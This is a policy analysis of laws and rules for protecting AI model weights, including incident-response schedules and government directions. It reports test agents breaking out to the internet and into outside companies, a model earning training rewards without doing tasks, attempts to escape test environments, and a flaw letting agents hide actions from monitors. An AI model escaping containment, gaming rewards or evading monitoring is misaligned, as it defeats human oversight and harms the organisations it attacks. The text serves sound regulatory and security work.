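The EU's most specific measures for protecting model weights are in the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. The Code details the AI Act's requirement for "adequate" cybersecurity. Its security commitment covers the most capable models throughout their lifecycle, until the developer publishes or securely deletes the weights. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, which addresses the objection that protecting such a model achieves little.

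A company that signs the Code must first define a "security goal", the set of attackers that its protections should withstand. The goal must include insiders, non-state outside attackers, and any other attackers the company expects, given what its models can do now and will likely be able to do soon. The Code does not say when a company should expect an attack by a state, so the developer rather than the government makes the most expensive decision, which is whether to defend against states.

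The company must then take measures to reach its goal. An appendix pairs objectives with particular steps:

| Objective | Step in the Code |
|---|---|
| Know where every copy is | A secure internal register of all devices and locations that store weights |
| Stop unauthorised reading | Encryption in storage and transit, and multifactor login for a list of approved people and programs, reviewed at least every six months |
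| Protect weights in use | Confidential computing, as appropriate |
| Make theft through an interface harder | Security review of software that can reach the weights, and limits on the rate of output |
| Reduce insider threats | Background checks on people who could get access, and protection against models that try to copy themselves |
| Check that the defences work | Independent security reviews and simulated attacks |

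A signatory may depart from a listed step if it uses an alternative that achieves the same objective. Because each item sets both a step and an outcome, a company that wants certainty can follow the step, while one with an unusual system can argue that a different measure meets the objective. This approach is the best existing model for a drafter to adapt, and it is close to what TSA arrived at after a year of exceptions.

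The Code does not bind anyone who has not signed it. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, a provider can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that European bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows neither must show that it complies by other adequate means. Only following a harmonised standard creates a legal presumption that the provider has met its duty. Signing the Code makes it easier for a provider to argue that its security is adequate, but the Commission can still disagree.

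### RAND's proposals for AI

Mitch and colleagues proposed rules for AI developers, drawing on the electricity standards and other American regimes for sectors including nuclear power, chemicals, health care and payment cards. They also interviewed 17 people from government, industry and cybersecurity, though few of them worked at AI companies at the time.

The comparison supports combining fixed rules with required outcomes. A security manager said the fixed rules for protecting classified information were easy to understand and follow. Others found such rules too rigid, and one warned of companies that finish the checklist and assume they are secure. The chemical regime instead set 18 outcomes, such as deterring theft and controlling access. This suits a university that keeps dangerous chemicals in one building, because it can lock the building without fencing the campus. But outcome-based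 rules require skilled people at both the regulator and the regulated organization. Small health-care providers, for example, struggled to write the risk assessments that American health-privacy law requires.

Specifying measures in rules also doesn't ensure that companies carry them out. The US Defense Department at first let contractors certify their own compliance with its security rules. When auditors examined a sample in 2019, they found that some had not even set up multifactor authentication. Even the simplest measures therefore require paying someone to check compliance.

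Mitch and colleagues outline four ways to govern AI security:

| Model | Who must comply | Security requirements | Their rating of the security achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | All developers of high-risk models | Fixed baseline at about SL3, with outcomes at SL3 to SL4 for the riskiest | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers that sell to the US government | Tiers that depend on how sensitive the government's use is | Medium |
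| Industry certification | Developers that join | Standards written by a consortium | Medium-low |
| Voluntary cooperation | Nobody | None in common, but shared intelligence and government testing | Low |

These ratings are the judgements of the researchers, who say there is too little public data on how secure companies became under each existing regime to tell which approach works best.

Their government-enforced model is the closest to the two-layer law discussed here, and its fixed baseline with outcomes above it is sensible. Its sample outcome is less sensible because it would require developers to prevent sophisticated states from gaining access to weights, stealing them or tampering with them. Taken literally, this would put a developer in breach of the rules whenever a state succeeded in stealing weights. Like the general duty, an outcome in secondary rules should set a standard for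 the defences themselves, as the 100-day example does.

The top tier of the federal-use model, for work with secret intelligence, would require the equivalent of SL5, which RAND had judged impossible a year earlier. Until SL5 is achievable, officials would have to either authorise no AI model for that work or authorise one that doesn't meet the requirement.

### The FRONTIER Act

A bill in the US Congress would rely partly on secondary rules to set preventive measures. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from the Office of Rep. Trahan describes a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security with narrow powers to make rules after public consultation. Within 180 days, the Under Secretary would have to set minimum requirements for the safety frameworks that large developers publish. Each framework would have to meet those requirements, cover the security of model weights, and incorporate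 widely accepted standards and practices. The developer would have to follow its framework, and an independent auditor would check each year that it had.

This could repair the main defect of the state laws, which is that they let a developer promise as little as it likes. Whether it does would depend on how the Under Secretary interprets "minimum requirements". These could be actual protections, such as a register of copies and multifactor login, or just headings that the document must contain. The summary does not make clear which is meant, so a drafter should state in the Act that the rules may set minimum levels of protection.

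The bill has three tiers, and each adds to the duties of the one below:

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or has started to | Publish a report on each model, report serious incidents |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years | Write, publish and follow a framework, undergo a yearly audit |
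| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending | Retain a licensed outside body to assess whether its safeguards are adequate |

The flaw is that Stealth, the invented company with a huge model and no product, would not have to write a security framework. It passes the spending test for the large tier but has no revenue. Lean, with its small but dangerous model, falls below the compute threshold, and the Under Secretary could not bring it in later because, according to the summary, the thresholds can only be raised. This protects small companies from gradually expanding regulation, but it assumes that dangerous models will keep getting more expensive to train.

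The timetable is also tight. A discussion draft that Trahan released with Representative Jay Obernolte in June 2026 had already combined published frameworks with outside audits, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026). *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examined a similar federal plan from OpenAI that month and warned that Congress might preempt state laws before the standards meant to replace them existed. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic AI risks. Its 180-day deadline reduces the danger of a gap, but agencies miss deadlines, and several standards for weights are still research projects. A safer bill would displace state rules only once the federal ones take effect.

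### A floor or a presumption

Specified measures can relate to the general duty in two ways. In UK telecoms law they are a minimum, and a company that takes them must still meet the general duty. Under a presumption of conformity, a company that meets a named standard is treated as having met its duty unless the regulator shows otherwise.

Lord Clement-Jones proposed the second approach in amendment 94 to the UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The amendment appears in UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), a list of amendments for the Lords committee. A company that complied with a designated standard would get the presumption for the matters that standard covers. Ministers would have to designate at least the international standard ISO/IEC 27001 and the British certificate Cyber Essentials Plus, and review the list every three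 years. A regulator could rebut the presumption if it had reasonable grounds to believe the company had still not met its duty.

An ordinary business benefits because it can buy one certificate, show it to several regulators and customers, and know roughly whether it complies. Regulators can spend their time on companies without a certificate. The amendment also limits the presumption to systems within the standard's scope, so a certificate for a company's offices would not cover its data centre.

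But neither scheme suits model weights. ISO/IEC 27001 certifies that a company has a proper process for assessing risks and choosing controls, but the company decides how much risk to accept. Cyber Essentials Plus checks five basic defences, such as firewalls and prompt software updates, against common attacks from the internet. In RAND's terms, these protect against amateurs and some professionals. If a law requires developers to withstand crime syndicates and, later, states, a Cyber Essentials Plus certificate isn't a sensible basis for presuming that they do.

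The power to rebut is of limited help because the regulator must first suspect a problem. Once it does, it could easily show "reasonable grounds", which is a low bar. But a regulator with few staff will tend to leave certified companies alone, and those companies will put their money into whatever the certificate covers. With model weights, the first sign of a mistake may be a theft that nobody can reverse.

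For now, the floor is the better design for AI developers. Parliament could still allow narrow presumptions for routine matters that have a mature standard, such as background checks or the physical security of a data centre. It could widen them once there is a tested standard for protecting model weights, which the EU's harmonised standards may eventually provide. No presumption should ever extend to the general duty as a whole, because that duty is meant to cover what the standards leave out.

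### When the rules go out of date

Security rules become outdated if nobody amends them. Mitch and colleagues report that the US government's cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants went more than a decade without a review, and that some plants found the standards no longer applied to their systems. But amending a binding rule takes time for good reasons. Khan points out that American agencies must consult the public and justify each change, which lets companies plan and makes it harder for them to capture the regulator in private.

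Legislators can force a review of the rules by setting an expiry date. TSA's pipeline directives expire after about a year, and the agency used the renewals to switch to outcome-based rules in 2022 and to require testing in 2023. But the chemical regime's legal authority expired in 2023, and the agency in charge has been unable to enforce the standards since. An expiry date is fairly safe when the regulator can renew the rules itself, but dangerous when renewal needs a vote in a busy legislature.

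A review date avoids that risk, because the rules stay in force while officials reconsider them. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require ministers to report on the legislation at least every five years, and amendments in the same list proposed shortening this to three years or two. NIS2 requires a review by October 2027 and every three years after that. Five years is too long for frontier AI, which in that time has gone from models that few people outside research had heard of to agents that break into companies. Rules on model weights need a review every year or two, with a published decision to keep, change or drop each measure. The regulator should also have to bring a review forward after a serious theft.

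Drafters can also reduce how much there is to review. Requirements for background checks, a register of copies and prompt removal of access when staff leave should last for years, so they belong in regulations. Figures such as the daily limit on outbound data belong in a code or in each developer's approved plan, where they are easier to change.

Tiers also allow security to rise without an amendment, if stricter measures apply automatically once a developer's models become more dangerous. But the tiers can themselves become outdated. In RAND's illustration, the middle tier starts at 10^23 training operations and requires a yearly audit. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, used about three times that much, so the tier would include many models that no serious thief would want. Lean's model, at 4 × 10^25, would fall in the same tier and would not be subject to the measures against state attackers.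 Tiers based on the class of attacker a model is likely to draw would stay appropriate for longer, provided that the government keeps its assessment of the attackers current.

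## Requiring a response, and fixing measures for particular incidents

Preventive measures will sometimes fail, so the law has to specify how a developer must respond. Section 105C of the *Communications Act 2003* requires telecoms providers to take measures to prevent adverse effects from a security compromise and to remedy any that occur. A drafter can apply both duties to model weights, but the duty to remedy achieves much less once a thief has a copy.

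### What a developer can still repair

The duty to prevent further harm is most useful while the intruder is still at work. In the earlier hypothetical, a thief limited to 20 gigabytes a day needed 100 days to remove 2 terabytes of weights. If the developer notices on day 60, the thief has 1.2 terabytes, which may not be enough to run the model. The developer can still prevent most of the harm by cutting the connection, cancelling the stolen login and moving the weights out of reach.

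If a thief took encrypted weights but never had the key, the developer can keep the stolen file unreadable by re-encrypting its own copies and destroying the old key everywhere. OpenAI took similar steps in July 2026, after agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reports that it isolated the saved copies of one family of research models in restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing their keys. It did this to contain a dangerous model, but a theft would call for much the same work.

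A developer can repair altered weights more completely, because it can return to a version saved before the change. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was learning to earn rewards in training without completing its tasks. The company discarded three days of training, resumed from an earlier saved version and changed the training tasks so that the model would not learn to do so again. No attacker was involved, but a developer would restore sabotaged weights in the same way. It would also have to find and remove the cause, since a model retrained on the same poisoned examples will learn from them again.

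The sooner a developer notices that its weights were altered, the less training it loses by restoring an earlier version. If an attacker altered the weights three months ago, the developer may lose three months of training. It also needs to know which saved version is clean, so it should keep a digital fingerprint of each one where an intruder can't change it. Models trained from an altered model may have the same fault. When OpenAI shut down its research model in July, it also stopped training and running the models derived from it.

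### After a copy is gone

Once a thief has a complete copy of a model, the developer can fix its own security but can't undo the theft. Most of the harm, however, comes later, when someone uses the model. The telecoms duty to prevent adverse effects covers effects outside the company, so a similar duty for AI developers would still require them to do a good deal of work after a theft.

The developer should first try to trace the stolen copy. Network records may show where the file went, and cloud companies can look for a customer who suddenly rents enough machines to run it. If a suspicious service appears online, the developer can compare its answers with those of the original model, although further training by the thief would make the comparison less reliable. Governments can help identify the culprit. American agencies publicly accused six China-based firms of extracting capabilities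 from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The alleged method, training a model on another model's answers, leaves many traces in the victim's customer records, whereas a spy who copies a file may leave far fewer.

The developer should also warn the people the thief is likely to attack. For a model that is good at finding software flaws, these include software makers and operators of essential services. Victims may not notice an attack themselves. When Claude models broke into three organisations during tests, Anthropic managed to reach two of them, and neither had detected the activity.

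Defenders then need help to prepare. The developer still has the model and can use it to look for flaws in widely used software before the thief does. OpenAI's agents found such a flaw in Brotli, a common data compression tool, while testing the company's own defences, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Finding a flaw protects users only once they receive the fix. Brotli's source code had contained a fix since February, but nobody had released a new version with it until OpenAI reported the danger.

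Defenders may also need a version of the model that will answer their questions. Hugging Face's investigators turned to open-weight models because the safeguards on advanced closed models wrongly flagged their analysis as an attack, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. After a theft, the thief could run the model without safeguards while the defenders' version still blocked their requests. A response rule should require the developer to give vetted defenders supervised access to a less restricted version through its own service.

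Finally, the developer has to improve its security before it resumes work, because the next model will probably be worth more than the stolen one and the thief already knows a way in.

### How far the duty to repair should extend

The telecoms duty to repair covers only the network or service. If Parliament replaced those words with "the weights and the systems that hold them", the duty would require little of a developer after a theft. The developer's own copy of the weights would be intact, and it might fix the security flaw within a week. It would then have nothing left to remedy, even if a criminal gang was using the model against hospitals. The duty to prevent further harm would require the developer to help stop the next attack, but not to help a hospital already under attack.

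A duty to remedy every effect on everyone would be too broad. It could make a developer liable for billions in damage that criminals caused, and give it a strong reason to hide a theft. Courts should decide compensation under liability law, where they can examine how much of the harm was the developer's fault.

The law could instead require the help that the developer is best placed to give. As an illustration, a developer would have to take appropriate and proportionate measures to:

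- remedy or mitigate adverse effects on the weights and on the systems that protect them;
- give technical help to anyone else whom the compromise harms.

The hospital would get help from engineers who know how the model behaves, but not money. UK telecoms providers already have to give proportionate help to another network if a compromise may spread to it.

The AI version of sections 105C and 105D of the *Communications Act 2003* should also apply when the developer has reasonable grounds to suspect a compromise. The existing sections apply where a compromise "occurs". A developer that sees an unusual login doesn't yet know whether one has occurred, and the model weights may be stolen by the time it is certain.

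The duty should end when the stolen model no longer gives the thief an advantage, for example because anyone can download an equally dangerous one. This may not take many years. According to CBS News, the Chinese company Moonshot says its open-weight model Kimi K3 still trails the best closed models but beats some of them at certain tasks.

### A schedule for six types of incident

Secondary rules could turn these general duties into specific measures. The schedule below is an illustration, not part of any Bill. The times run from when the developer learns of the trigger, or would have learned of it if its required monitoring had worked.

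| Incident and trigger | Measures | Time allowed | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected access: an alert suggests unauthorised access to weights, and staff can't rule it out | Pause the activity, block outgoing data, save the records | 30 minutes | Someone outside the project confirms in writing that the alert was false, or the developer has met the conditions for the incident it turned out to be |
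| Confirmed exfiltration: evidence shows that all or part of the weights have left | Cut the route, lock down remaining copies, change keys and logins, trace the copy, warn likely targets, help defenders | 1 hour to cut the route, 24 hours to lock down copies and send first warnings, 7 days for a plan to help defenders | Outside testers try the thief's route and similar ones, and fail |
| Insider misuse: someone uses valid access for an unauthorised purpose | Suspend all of that person's access, secure their devices and records, review what they did | 1 hour to suspend, 7 days to review | Someone outside the team approves each permission before the developer restores it |
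| Alteration: weights don't match their fingerprint, or someone has planted training data | Stop using the model and those derived from it, keep the altered version as evidence, restore a clean one | 4 hours to stop, no fixed time to restore | The developer has removed the cause, and the restored model passes new tests |
| Compromise at a host or contractor that holds weights or can reach them | Disconnect it, cancel shared logins, secure or remove the weights it holds, search the developer's own network | 24 hours | An independent check of the host or contractor, or a move to another one |
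| Model outside its limits: a model gets past, or tries to get past, a control that protects weights | Stop that run, then similar ones, cancel any logins it could have reached, lock down the weights | At once for that run, 30 minutes for the rest | The developer has explained and closed the route, then restarts one kind of work at a time |

The 30-minute limit for suspected access comes from a rule OpenAI adopted for its own research. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes automated monitors that page the safety, security and research teams about a likely breach of a critical boundary. If the teams can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company also aims to send alerts within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, so an intruder could have up to an hour between detection and the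 pause. A law could set the same rule for every developer. Somani and colleagues found in 2025 that the industry had no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

The row on confirmed exfiltration has the weakest support, because there had been no confirmed theft of weights by the end of 2025. The nearest guide to timing is the work of OpenAI, which linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July and reported the weights of the research models locked down by 23 July. On 29 July it found another saved version from the same family still running. The 24-hour limit is therefore stricter than a leading developer achieved, but a developer with a complete register of its copies should be able to meet it.

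One hour is a reasonable limit for removing the access of an employee suspected of misuse. Anthropic contained its contractors' misuse of Mythos Preview within 90 minutes of learning of it, and the North American electricity standards give a utility 24 hours to revoke a departing employee's access. An employee under suspicion has more reason to hurry than one who is just leaving. Because the suspicion may be wrong, any suspension should be on full pay and shouldn't count as a finding of guilt, or managers will hesitate to use it.

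Anthropic's February rollback supports the main measure for altered weights, and its work in April supports the condition for resuming. That month the company froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks, and required every repaired environment to pass a new review before using it in another training run. The schedule sets no deadline for restoring the weights, because a rushed developer might restore a version that the attacker had also changed. Meanwhile, a developer can switch customers to an older, clean model.

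Recent attacks on Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other companies, show why hosts need their own row. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that the company discovered a first breach on 6 October. On 24 October intruders reached its development machines through a cloud provider that hosted those machines. Fireworks hired outside investigators, notified the affected customers and worked on revoking stolen credentials. *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (UNN, 2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, says the first attackers also got access to partly built AI models in some cases.

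The software company Notion disconnected its systems from Fireworks on 3 November, deleted the data it held there and ended the relationship, according to UA.News' *Cyberattack on Fireworks AI exposed Notion customers’ chats*. That was ten days after the second intrusion, though Notion may have learned of it later. Ten days is far too long if the host can still reach a developer's weights. But a developer can't simply leave a cloud company that runs most of its business, so the rule should let it keep unaffected parts of the service running once it has isolated them. The rule should also let the developer preserve evidence before deleting anything.

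When a model goes outside its limits, the first response has to be automatic because an agent can act before people can meet. Anthropic built a classifier, a program that sorts a model's actions into safe and suspect, to watch for attempts to escape from test environments. It blocks a suspect action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused research use of its most capable models wherever they could run code or use tools that could access the internet. It then decided separately when each kind of work could resume.

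The last row also shows a limit on the minister's power. The definition of a security compromise suggested earlier does not cover a model's attacks on outsiders when those attacks don't affect protected weights, so regulations under that law could not require a response to them.

### What the pauses of 2026 show about restarting

Two of the leading companies stopped frontier research several times in 2026, so developers can no longer argue that doing so is unrealistic. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on tasks, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned run for longer. Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models, its riskier training environments and most new product features. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and set strict criteria that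 each team had to meet before going back.

These measures were expensive. OpenAI refers to "great cost and delays", and estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. The companies also chose which work to stop and for how long, and they could keep serving customers meanwhile. Their experience shows that large developers can survive targeted stops of a few weeks, but it provides little evidence about small developers or six-month stops.

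A pause can also end too early. On 5 July, before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI found that someone had gained administrator control of an internal software service. It took the service offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses it had found. It resumed cyber tests on 7 July, and the next day agents reached the internet again through the rebuilt service. OpenAI had repaired the weaknesses it knew about but hadn't understood what the agents were doing. The schedule therefore requires a developer to explain how an escape happened before restarting.

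Even a long overhaul doesn't guarantee safety. In September, weeks after the August pause, a configuration error gave one of OpenAI's research models limited internet access. The company again stopped training its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, after barring internet access and using teams of agents to attack its defences. Later in October, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported vulnerabilities from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this, according to The Straits Times.

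The schedule therefore requires outside testers after a confirmed theft. Requiring them after every suspicious login would be impractical, because few people are qualified and the developer might wait weeks for them. For lesser incidents, a decision by someone outside the project is a reasonable substitute.

### Making other developers act

A theft from one developer often reveals a weakness that others share. OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and it found its models' three break-ins. The search was voluntary, and another company might not have looked.

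*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (Ortega, 2025) would give a government agency the power to make every relevant developer respond to an incident. The proposal has three stages. Before releasing a model, the developer writes a "national security case", a structured argument that the model doesn't pose an unacceptable threat, with evidence for each claim. Any event that weakens one of these claims counts as an incident, and the developer must report it within 24 hours so that the agency can coordinate containment if necessary. The agency can then investigate the cause and use a "security-strengthening authority" to make all relevant developers improve their procedures.

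Ortega illustrates this with a hypothetical attack on an electricity grid. A developer has claimed that its model's safeguards resist manipulation, then finds that someone has bypassed them to write deceptive emails to the grid's employees. The developer tells the agency within six hours, and the agency warns the grid. Twenty days later the agency begins to investigate, identifies the method used to bypass the safeguards, and requires developers to test their models against it.

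The proposal covers models already released to the public, but its method would also suit the protection of model weights. A developer could claim in its security plan that no single employee can copy the weights. If a test showed that one employee could, that would count as an incident even if nobody had stolen the weights. Nuclear regulation already works this way. In 2024, an American plant had to report that a backup structure for containing radiation had been out of service for eight hours, although there was no sign of a meltdown.

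The main weakness is that a developer can reduce the number of incidents by making fewer claims. Ortega acknowledges this and suggests that the agency review each case before release. A schedule in regulations avoids the problem for the six common types of incident, because the minister writes the triggers. To catch weaknesses specific to one company, regulations could add a seventh trigger for any event that disproves a claim in the developer's approved plan.

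For the power over the whole industry, Ortega relies on American precedents:

| Event | What regulators then required of the industry |
|---|---|
| Fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant, 1975 | New fire safety rules in 1980, after a research programme |
| Three Mile Island nuclear accident, 1979 | At least two government inspectors working at every plant |
| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | Reinforced cockpit doors on airliners |

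These cases show that regulators can impose an upgrade on companies that had no accident. They are weaker evidence that the upgrades worked, which Ortega doesn't try to measure. The argument for copying them is that AI could also kill thousands of people in a short time, but harms of similar scale may need different rules. The five years between the fire and the new rules would also be far too long for AI, because a developer may replace its systems several times in that period.

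In a faster version, once the regulator had confirmed how a theft happened, it would send the other developers a confidential description. Each would have 14 days to check for the same weakness and report the result. Those that found it would have to fix it by a deadline, using any method that worked. Pipeline operators' requests for hundreds of exceptions suggest that the regulator shouldn't order every company to install the same fix. The regulator should keep the description short, since a thief who obtained it could use it to attack companies that hadn't yet fixed the weakness.

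Ortega leaves two questions open: how to judge whether an upgrade is proportionate, and whether the agency would have the technical staff to investigate. The existing legal test can settle the first. Hiring the staff is harder, and without them the agency could make the whole industry pay for the wrong repair.

### Fixed measures or judgement

The main argument for fixing measures in advance is that they make the response faster. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. Staff traced it to agents in a cyber test, and those on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI now says that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Its report doesn't give the number of similar alerts that turned out to be harmless, so it is hard to judge how unreasonable the decision was. But a rule that required stopping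 the test until someone understood the activity would have spared the staff on call that decision.

Fixed measures also prevent bargaining in a crisis. Without them, a security team that wants to stop an expensive training run has to persuade colleagues who are under pressure to finish it. OpenAI's safety framework had already committed it to pausing development if a model reached the "Critical" level of cyber risk, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). When the company decided in August that Astra, an unreleased model, presented that level of risk, it paused some of its work for safety reasons for the first time. The commitment probably made this easier, although the Hugging Face incident had also added urgency. However, OpenAI could have changed its own framework, which a developer can't do with regulations.

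But a fixed response can fail if the diagnosis is wrong. A developer that treats a theft as an insider's mistake might suspend one account while an intruder keeps copying weights through another. The rules should therefore require a developer to follow the strictest row that the evidence plausibly supports until it can rule that row out.

A hasty response can also destroy evidence. Switching off a machine erases its memory, which may hold the intruder's tools or the address the weights were sent to. A rule that only required developers to shut down affected systems would encourage this. The schedule instead requires them to block outgoing data and save records, which usually stops the theft without erasing the memory.

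Cutting off one stolen login may alert an intruder who has others, so investigators sometimes prefer to watch for a few hours until they have found them all. The rules could allow this delay if a senior person approves it in writing and the developer has already blocked every route by which the model weights could leave.

Box-ticking is harder to prevent, because a developer could satisfy a rule to investigate every alert by dismissing most of them. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. A regulator can discourage box-ticking by checking a sample of dismissed alerts. It would learn more from this than from counting how many alerts the developer closed on time.

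Someone might even set off alarms deliberately to halt a competitor's work. This matters more the longer the stop lasts. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a training run costs $2 million a day and a theft would cost society $10 billion. A six-hour stop costs $500,000, so it is worthwhile if it has more than a 1 in 20,000 chance of preventing the theft. A two-week stop costs $28 million, so it needs a chance of more than about 1 in 360. The real figures are unknown, but a short stop is justified on much weaker evidence than a long one.

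The rules should therefore fix the measures that are quick, easy to reverse and useful whatever the cause. These include pausing the activity, blocking outgoing data, saving records, suspending accounts and locking down copies. People should determine what caused the incident and decide whom to warn first, how to trace a copy and how long a stop should last. The rules can specify who decides whether to restart and what evidence they need, but someone still has to judge whether the evidence is good enough.

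A developer should be able to depart from a fixed measure that would make things worse, if a senior person records the reason at the time and sends it to the regulator afterwards. It should also practise the schedule, as Somani and colleagues recommend for escalation procedures in general. An exercise at night would show whether anyone on duty has the authority to stop a training run.

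## Government directions for cases the rules did not foresee

A schedule of incidents covers only the events its drafters foresaw. Suppose British intelligence learns that a foreign agency has recruited an engineer at a company that hosts a developer's weights. Nobody has touched the weights yet, so nothing in the schedule applies. The developer's general security duty still applies, but the developer can't respond to a threat it doesn't know about, and the government may not want to explain how it knows. The government needs the power to order the developer to move the weights that night.

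A direction is a government order that requires a named company to do, or not do, a particular thing. Governments usually want this power alongside duties and rules because they have intelligence that companies lack, and because a company may refuse a costly step that mostly benefits other people. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, concluded in September 2025 that the UK government lacked the powers to intervene in an AI crisis and relied on voluntary commitments that were "imperfect and fragile". According to Gevao's summary in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, the Centre recommended emergency powers to obtain information from AI companies, direct their actions and, if necessary, restrict access to their models.

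The list is sensible, but each power needs limits. The drafter must decide who may give an order, what they must establish first, whom they must consult, whether the order can be secret, how long it lasts and how the company can challenge it.

### Orders about suppliers

UK telecoms law already has a power of this kind. Under the high-risk vendor provisions of the *Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021*, the Secretary of State can designate a supplier on national security grounds, then direct named phone and broadband companies to limit their use of its products. Each direction must be necessary for national security and proportionate. In October 2022 the government designated the Chinese equipment maker Huawei and directed 35 companies to remove its equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. After consulting the companies, it extended the planned deadline for removing Huawei equipment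 from the network core, the most sensitive part, by 11 months.

The government now wants similar powers over other essential services. Part 4 of the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill originally let ministers direct only the companies that the Bill regulates, when a compromise of their systems threatens national security. In August 2026 the government proposed adding directions about vendors, which could require extra security, a phased withdrawal or a ban on buying from a supplier. Liz Lloyd, the cyber security minister, said the change would let the government "act before a threat materializes, not just after the damage is done", according to IT Pro's *UK gov floats new essential services measures*.

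UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026) would let a minister give a "vendor direction" if the minister concludes that an organisation's use of someone else's goods, services or facilities creates or could create a risk to national security. The minister must also consider the direction necessary and its requirements proportionate. The minister must first consult the recipient and the vendor as far as is reasonably practicable. The direction must give reasons and allow a reasonable time for each step. The minister need not consult or give reasons if the minister thinks doing so would harm national security. The minister could also forbid the recipient to reveal that the direction exists, if secrecy is necessary and proportionate.

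Another amendment would let ministers set up a scheme requiring organisations to refer certain purchases to the government, which would then decide whether to give a direction. Lord Holmes, quoted by Mondaq, said this could force companies to submit technology contracts to the Cabinet Office for clearance before signing them.

### Whether Part 4 could protect weights

The same amendments would extend the original power, in clause 43, beyond regulated companies. Ministers could make regulations naming anyone who provides "essential goods or services", meaning those whose absence would risk disrupting an essential activity. If hospitals or banks came to depend on a developer's model, ministers could probably name the developer.

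A clause 43 direction might still not protect a developer's most valuable weights, because it has to concern a system that the company uses or relies on to provide the essential service, or a system associated with it. The servers that process a hospital's queries clearly qualify. A research cluster holding next year's model may not, unless it counts as "associated", and a developer that wanted to resist an order would argue that it doesn't. The rest of the Bill has the same gap, because it protects services rather than secrets such as model weights.

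With a foreign developer, vendor directions may be more useful because they go to its customers. A minister who thought an American company's security was dangerously weak could tell British energy firms to stop using its model until the company improved. The proposed clause applies wherever the vendor is established. This would give the government bargaining power over a company it can't inspect, but it would be slow and couldn't stop a theft in progress.

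### Australia's last-resort powers

Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 fits the Friday-night case more closely. Since 2021 it has let the home affairs minister authorise three kinds of action after a serious cyber incident, or when one is imminent. Officials can then require a company to provide information, order it to do or stop doing something, or ask the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, to work on the company's systems directly.

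The minister must be satisfied that the incident poses a material risk of serious harm to Australia's stability, defence or national security, and that no existing regulatory system could provide a practical and effective response. An order to act also requires that the company be unwilling or unable to take all reasonable steps to deal with the incident. The prime minister and the defence minister must agree before the agency can step in.

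| | UK telecoms vendor orders | Proposed UK vendor directions | Australia's last-resort powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of State | Secretary of State or Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster | Home affairs minister, with two colleagues for direct intervention |
| Main finding | Necessary for national security, and proportionate | A supplier's product creates or could create a national security risk | A serious incident that the company can't or won't deal with |
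| Consultation | Companies and vendor, unless this would harm national security | The same | The company, unless delay would defeat the purpose |
| Length | Until the minister revokes it | Until the minister revokes it | Up to 20 days, then a new authorisation |

The Australian test suits AI developers better because it is consistent with the general duty. A developer that is already doing everything reasonable keeps control of its own response, and the government takes over only if the developer is unable or unwilling to respond adequately. But the test doesn't cover the Friday-night case, in which the developer is willing and able to act but lacks the necessary information. The law should therefore also allow the government to issue an order when it holds information that it can't safely share.

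Direct intervention is harder to justify for model weights. A government team working inside a developer's systems may get access to the weights, which creates another route for theft. The team may also know less about a training cluster than the people who built it. A drafter could include this power for cases where a developer has collapsed or its management is compromised, but shouldn't expect it to be used often.

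### Shutting down data centres and AI systems

Some British politicians want a more drastic power, which would allow rogue AI systems to be shut down. The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed it in the Commons with the support of Control AI, a group that campaigns for stricter regulation, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. Eleven MPs backed the proposal. Andrea Miotti, who runs Control AI, said the power would help if attackers were using British data centres or if someone were developing superintelligent AI in Britain.

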